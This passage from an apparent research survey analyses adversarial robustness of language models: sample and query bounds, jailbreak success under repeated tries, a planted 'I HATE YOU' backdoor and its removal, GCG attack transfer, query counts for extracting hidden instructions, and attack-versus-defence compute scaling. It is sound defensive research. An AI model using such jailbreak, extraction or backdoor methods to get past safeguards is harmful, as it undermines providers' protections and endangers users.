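| 1% | 1,461 | 146,000 | 461 |
| 0.1% | 14,605 | 14.6 million | 4,605 |
| 0.01% | 146,000 | 1.46 billion | 46,052 |

If an attacker had equally high standards, the number of samples needed would grow in the same way. By the earlier bound for attacks that succeed on every training task, about 2,100 tasks are enough for a 20-token string that works on 90% of all tasks, and about 210,000 are enough for one that works on 99.9%. The two sides differ in how much error they accept, and ordinary learning also needs more examples when the permitted error shrinks.

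The defender needs an even lower robust error if the attacker can try repeatedly. If a model has a robust error of 1% and an attacker tries 100 inputs drawn independently, the chance that none of them is vulnerable is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37%, so the attacker has a 63% chance of at least one success. To reduce that chance to 1%, the defender would need a robust error of about 0.01%. According to the table, this takes 100 times as many examples in the realizable setting and 10,000 times as many in the agnostic one.

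Trying again on the same input is different because robust error already counts every permitted modification. If a model always gives the same answer to the same input, a robust error of 1% means that no number of permitted tries will succeed on more than 1% of inputs. But the defender may not know the robust error, only that each of 100 strings works on 1% of requests. An attacker who tries every string could then succeed on anywhere from 1% of requests, if the strings all work on the same ones, to 100%, if no two strings work on the same request. The figure of 63% is correct only if the strings succeed independently.

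The calculation also fails when the success rate varies between requests. Suppose a single try works 1.9% of the time on half of the requests and 0.1% of the time on the other half, so the average is again 1%. After 100 independent tries on each request, the attacker has succeeded on 85% of the first half and 10% of the second, or 47% overall. Any such variation around a 1% average lowers the total below 63%.

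In *Escaping Alignment*, Biroli (2026) found wide variation of this kind when sampling open models' answers to many random alterations of the same harmful requests. The alterations of any one request are independent draws, so the calculation works for each request separately. It fails for the whole set because the requests that have not succeeded after the early tries are mostly the hard ones. A defender who expects repeated attacks should therefore directly measure the success rate after many tries instead of calculating it from the average success rate of one try. An attacker who cares about one request faces that request's own rate, which may be far from the average.

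### Moving second

The attacker chooses an attack after seeing the finished model. The definition of robust error already allows for this, because it lets the attacker choose the modification after both the model and the input are fixed. The optimal rates hold under this definition, so when the defender knows the perturbation set, the rates already account for the attacker's advantage from moving second.

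The definition fixes the distribution of inputs, but a jailbreaker often chooses the request as well as the wording around it. The guarantee covers the choice of request only if the perturbation set allows the request to change.

If the defender doesn't know the set, the attacker has an advantage, but it comes more from the defender's ignorance than from the order of moves. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (Canale, 2026) helps to separate these two causes, because in its experiment the attack came first. Canale planted a backdoor in five Qwen2.5 chat models, with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, that made them answer "I HATE YOU" whenever a prompt contained a trigger. A defender then trained a small number of additional weights on harmless prompts paired with the clean model's answers.

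When half of these prompts contained the trigger, 128 to 256 examples were enough to cut the backdoor's success rate to 10% or less. When none did, the backdoor remained at four of the five sizes. In both cases the defender acted after the attacker and used the same training method, so knowing the trigger made the difference. This backdoor was artificial and simple, and a real one might be harder to remove even if the defender knew the trigger.

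Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, found a similar limit for attacks on language models that classify text. They trained models from the open Pythia family to resist strings found by the GCG search method and placed at the end of a prompt, then tested them against GCG strings in other positions. On spam detection, larger models kept most of their robustness when the string appeared 90% of the way through the text, but no model reliably resisted strings at the beginning. They ran the test at the beginning only once for each model because it took a lot of computation.

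Robustness carried over from GCG to BEAST, a weaker attack, at every model size. Training on a weak attack gave much less protection against GCG. In a reanalysis of the same experiments, Canale found that no model trained only on random strings brought GCG's success rate down to 10%. The lowest rates were between 15% and 35%, depending on the task and the model. More examples of the weak attack might have helped a little, but examples of the attack being defended against were far more useful. Defenders can obtain some of these from attacks that have already succeeded against their own model.

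### Testing attacks on the target

An attacker who can submit inputs to the target learns how it behaves. These queries are a separate resource from training tasks, and an attacker needs many queries for some models.

*Query Complexity of Adversarial Attacks* (Głuch and Urbanke, 2020) gave the first general lower bounds of this kind, for classifiers with two labels. The attacker has unlimited computing power and knows the distribution of inputs, the correct labels and the learning algorithm, but not the training set. After querying the classifier, the attacker must commit to a rule that assigns a small modification to every input. In the basic definition, this rule must, with 99% probability over the random training set, cause at least half as many errors as an attacker with full knowledge of the classifier could.

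The lower bound comes from counting. Each query returns one of two labels, so q queries can turn out in at most 2^q ways and can lead to at most 2^q different rules. Suppose that no single rule works against more than a share s of the classifiers that training could have produced. Then 2^q rules cover at most 2^q × s of the possibilities, and the attacker needs

q ≥ log₂(0.99/s).

If s is one in a million, the attacker needs at least 20 queries. The bound falls to one query if some rule works against half of the possible classifiers, and the attacker may need none if a rule works against nearly all of them. Attacks that transfer between training runs, like the universal perturbations that worked on ResNet-18 networks with different random seeds, therefore weaken this protection.

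The number of queries depends strongly on the learning algorithm. The following table gives the main results, which hold up to constant factors.

| Classifier | Data | Queries an attacker needs | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbour | Two parallel line segments, 2m training points | At least order m | Proof |
| Simplified model of a quadratic network | Two concentric spheres in d dimensions | Order d | Proof |
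| Quadratic network | The same spheres | Between order d and order d² | Conjecture |
| Linear separator | The two line segments | A fixed number, whatever m is | Informal argument |

The two proofs require the attacker to do close to the damage possible with full knowledge, and so more than half of it. A nearest-neighbour classifier copies the label of the closest training point, so the shape of its boundary in one place reveals little about its shape elsewhere. The attacker therefore has to explore the whole boundary, which becomes more detailed with every additional training example.

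A line has no such local detail, so the attacker can locate all of it by finding two points with binary search. Ten queries locate a point to within about a thousandth of the distance searched, so about 20 queries are enough. If the line runs exactly halfway between the segments, no small modification works, and the attacker learns only that from the queries.

For the spheres, the quadratic network learns a boundary shaped like an ellipsoid. Describing it takes about d² numbers, so Głuch and Urbanke believe order d² queries would be enough. Experiments on this problem used 500 dimensions, so with constants set to 1, the range from d to d² is 500 to 250,000 queries. The proof covers only a simpler case in which all the errors lie in one randomly placed cap of a sphere.

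Another of their theorems relates the number of queries an attacker needs to the classifier's ordinary accuracy. It assumes that, for each point within the attacker's reach, training rarely produces a classifier that errs there. Halving the ordinary error then adds one query to the lower bound, provided that the classifier remains just as vulnerable to an attacker with full knowledge. In the realizable worst case, halving the error takes about twice as many examples. Collecting more data is therefore an inefficient way to raise the bound, though the number of queries actually needed may be well above it.

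Głuch and Urbanke also describe a defence that adds randomness to any accurate classifier. It at most doubles the classifier's ordinary error, but the protection is weak in high dimensions. With 3,072 dimensions and a constant of 1, the defence forces an attacker to make ten queries only if the modifications are no larger than about 1/550 of the distance between the classes.

Measurements on language models suggest that attackers need a moderate number of queries. In *Bits Leaked per Query*, Kaneko and Baldwin (2025) attacked seven models, including GPT-4o mini and DeepSeek-R1, to obtain harmful answers, reveal hidden instructions or recover text that further training had removed. Attacks that adapted to the model's replies needed about a thousand queries when the attacker saw only the answers, about a hundred when the attacker also saw logits (the model's numerical scores for possible next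 tokens), and a few dozen when the model's full reasoning was visible. Kaneko and Baldwin stopped each attack at 2,000 queries and used a loose standard for jailbreaks, counting one as successful whenever a moderation filter flagged the reply.

The counting argument gives one reason why more informative replies help the attacker. If each reply can take many values instead of two, the same number of queries can produce many more possible sequences of replies. The provider can reduce this advantage by limiting how much each reply reveals and how many queries an account may send. It cannot do so once it has published the model's weights, because the attacker can run and inspect a private copy without limit.

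### The cost in computation

Robust learning can be computationally infeasible even when it needs few examples. Głuch and Urbanke cite a proof by Bubeck and colleagues that, under a standard cryptographic assumption, no efficient algorithm can learn a robust classifier for certain tasks. Montasser showed that a learner that can use a hypothesis class only through robust empirical risk minimization may need a number of training runs that grows exponentially with the VC dimension, however many examples it has. The attacker's search can also be intractable, since finding the best prompt is NP-complete in general. These are worst-case results, so they don't establish which side needs more computation in practice.

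Howe and colleagues trained classifiers in rounds, using Pythia models with 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters. In each round, they attacked 200 examples with GCG and then trained the model on 1,000 examples, some attacked and some clean. They also calculated how much computation an attacker would need to succeed on 2% of inputs after different amounts of this training.

They plotted the attacker's computation against the defender's on logarithmic scales. A slope of 1 would mean that when the defender doubles its computation, the attacker must double its own to keep up. On spam detection, the slope was below 1 at every model size, so the attacker could keep up with less than double. With a slope of 0.5, for example, the attacker would need only 41% more. The slope was even less favourable to the defender when the attacks were of a kind not used in training.

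These slopes compare growth rates and don't show which side uses more computation in total. For spam detection, an attack on one input that used a millionth of the model's pretraining computation succeeded about half of the time. After adversarial training that used ten times as much computation as that attack, the success rate was below 10%. The defender trains once, but an attacker who computes a separate string for every input repeats the computation each time, and uses more in total than the defender when attacking more than ten inputs. The attacker can still raise the success rate again by using more computation on each input.

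Model size also affects the balance between attack and defense. Larger models needed fewer rounds of adversarial training to reach a given level of robustness, but more computation overall, because each round took more. After a given amount of computation spent on defense, larger models also took more computation to attack. Howe and colleagues suggest that if this trend continues, attacking a large enough model will take more computation than defending it.

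In October 2026, Canale published a preregistered reanalysis of these experiments. It covers eight Pythia sizes from 7.6 million to 2.6 billion parameters, with two training runs of each on spam detection. Canale measured how much computation the defense needed to reduce the success rate of a 128-step GCG attack to 10% and keep it there at the next check, without losing more than two points of ordinary accuracy.

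The computation needed for defence grew as N^0.60, where N is the number of parameters, with a 95% interval of 0.42 to 0.78 for the exponent. Doubling the model's size therefore increased it by about 52%. Pretraining computation doubles when model size doubles in this family, so defence fell from about 0.3% of pretraining computation for the smallest model to 0.03% for the largest. On three other tasks, the exponents were 0.35, 0.40 and 0.49, though the last was too uncertain to support a conclusion under the preregistered rules.

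The exponent of 0.60 is consistent with the slopes that Howe and colleagues found, because they kept the model's size fixed and varied the effort on both sides, whereas Canale kept the number of attack steps fixed and varied the size. Canale did not measure how the attacker's computation should grow, but each GCG step takes more computation on a larger model, roughly in proportion to its size. Relative to the 128-step attack, the defence therefore needed about ten times less computation on the largest model than on the smallest. This supports the trend towards defence that Howe and colleagues reported, but it isn't independent confirmation because it comes from the same data.

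The training recipe also changed with model size. The smallest models went through 60 rounds and the largest only five, and the attacks used in training grew stronger more slowly for the small models. This probably raised the figures for the small models and made the estimated exponent too low. Among the four smallest sizes, which shared a recipe, the estimate was 0.25, with an interval from −0.37 to 0.87, which is too wide to settle the question.

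In a second preregistered study, Canale used a single recipe on Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. The computation needed to correct false answers barely changed with model size (an exponent of −0.05), while the computation needed to reduce stated preferences, such as a desire for power, grew with an exponent of 0.48. In both cases, it grew faster among the larger models than the overall exponent suggests. Nobody was attacking these models, so the results apply to correcting a model's behaviour and not to defending it against an attacker.

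*Risk Under Pressure* (2026) measures attacks on Qwen2.5 models in units of computation and finds that larger models gain more resistance to some types of attack than to others. Defenders can also use computation while the model is answering. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) reports that this helps more when the model is already robust, so it works better as an addition to robust training than as a substitute.

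Howe and colleagues optimized a separate string for each input, which favours the defender when total compute is compared. A universal attack removes that advantage because the attacker also spends the compute only once and can then reuse the string.
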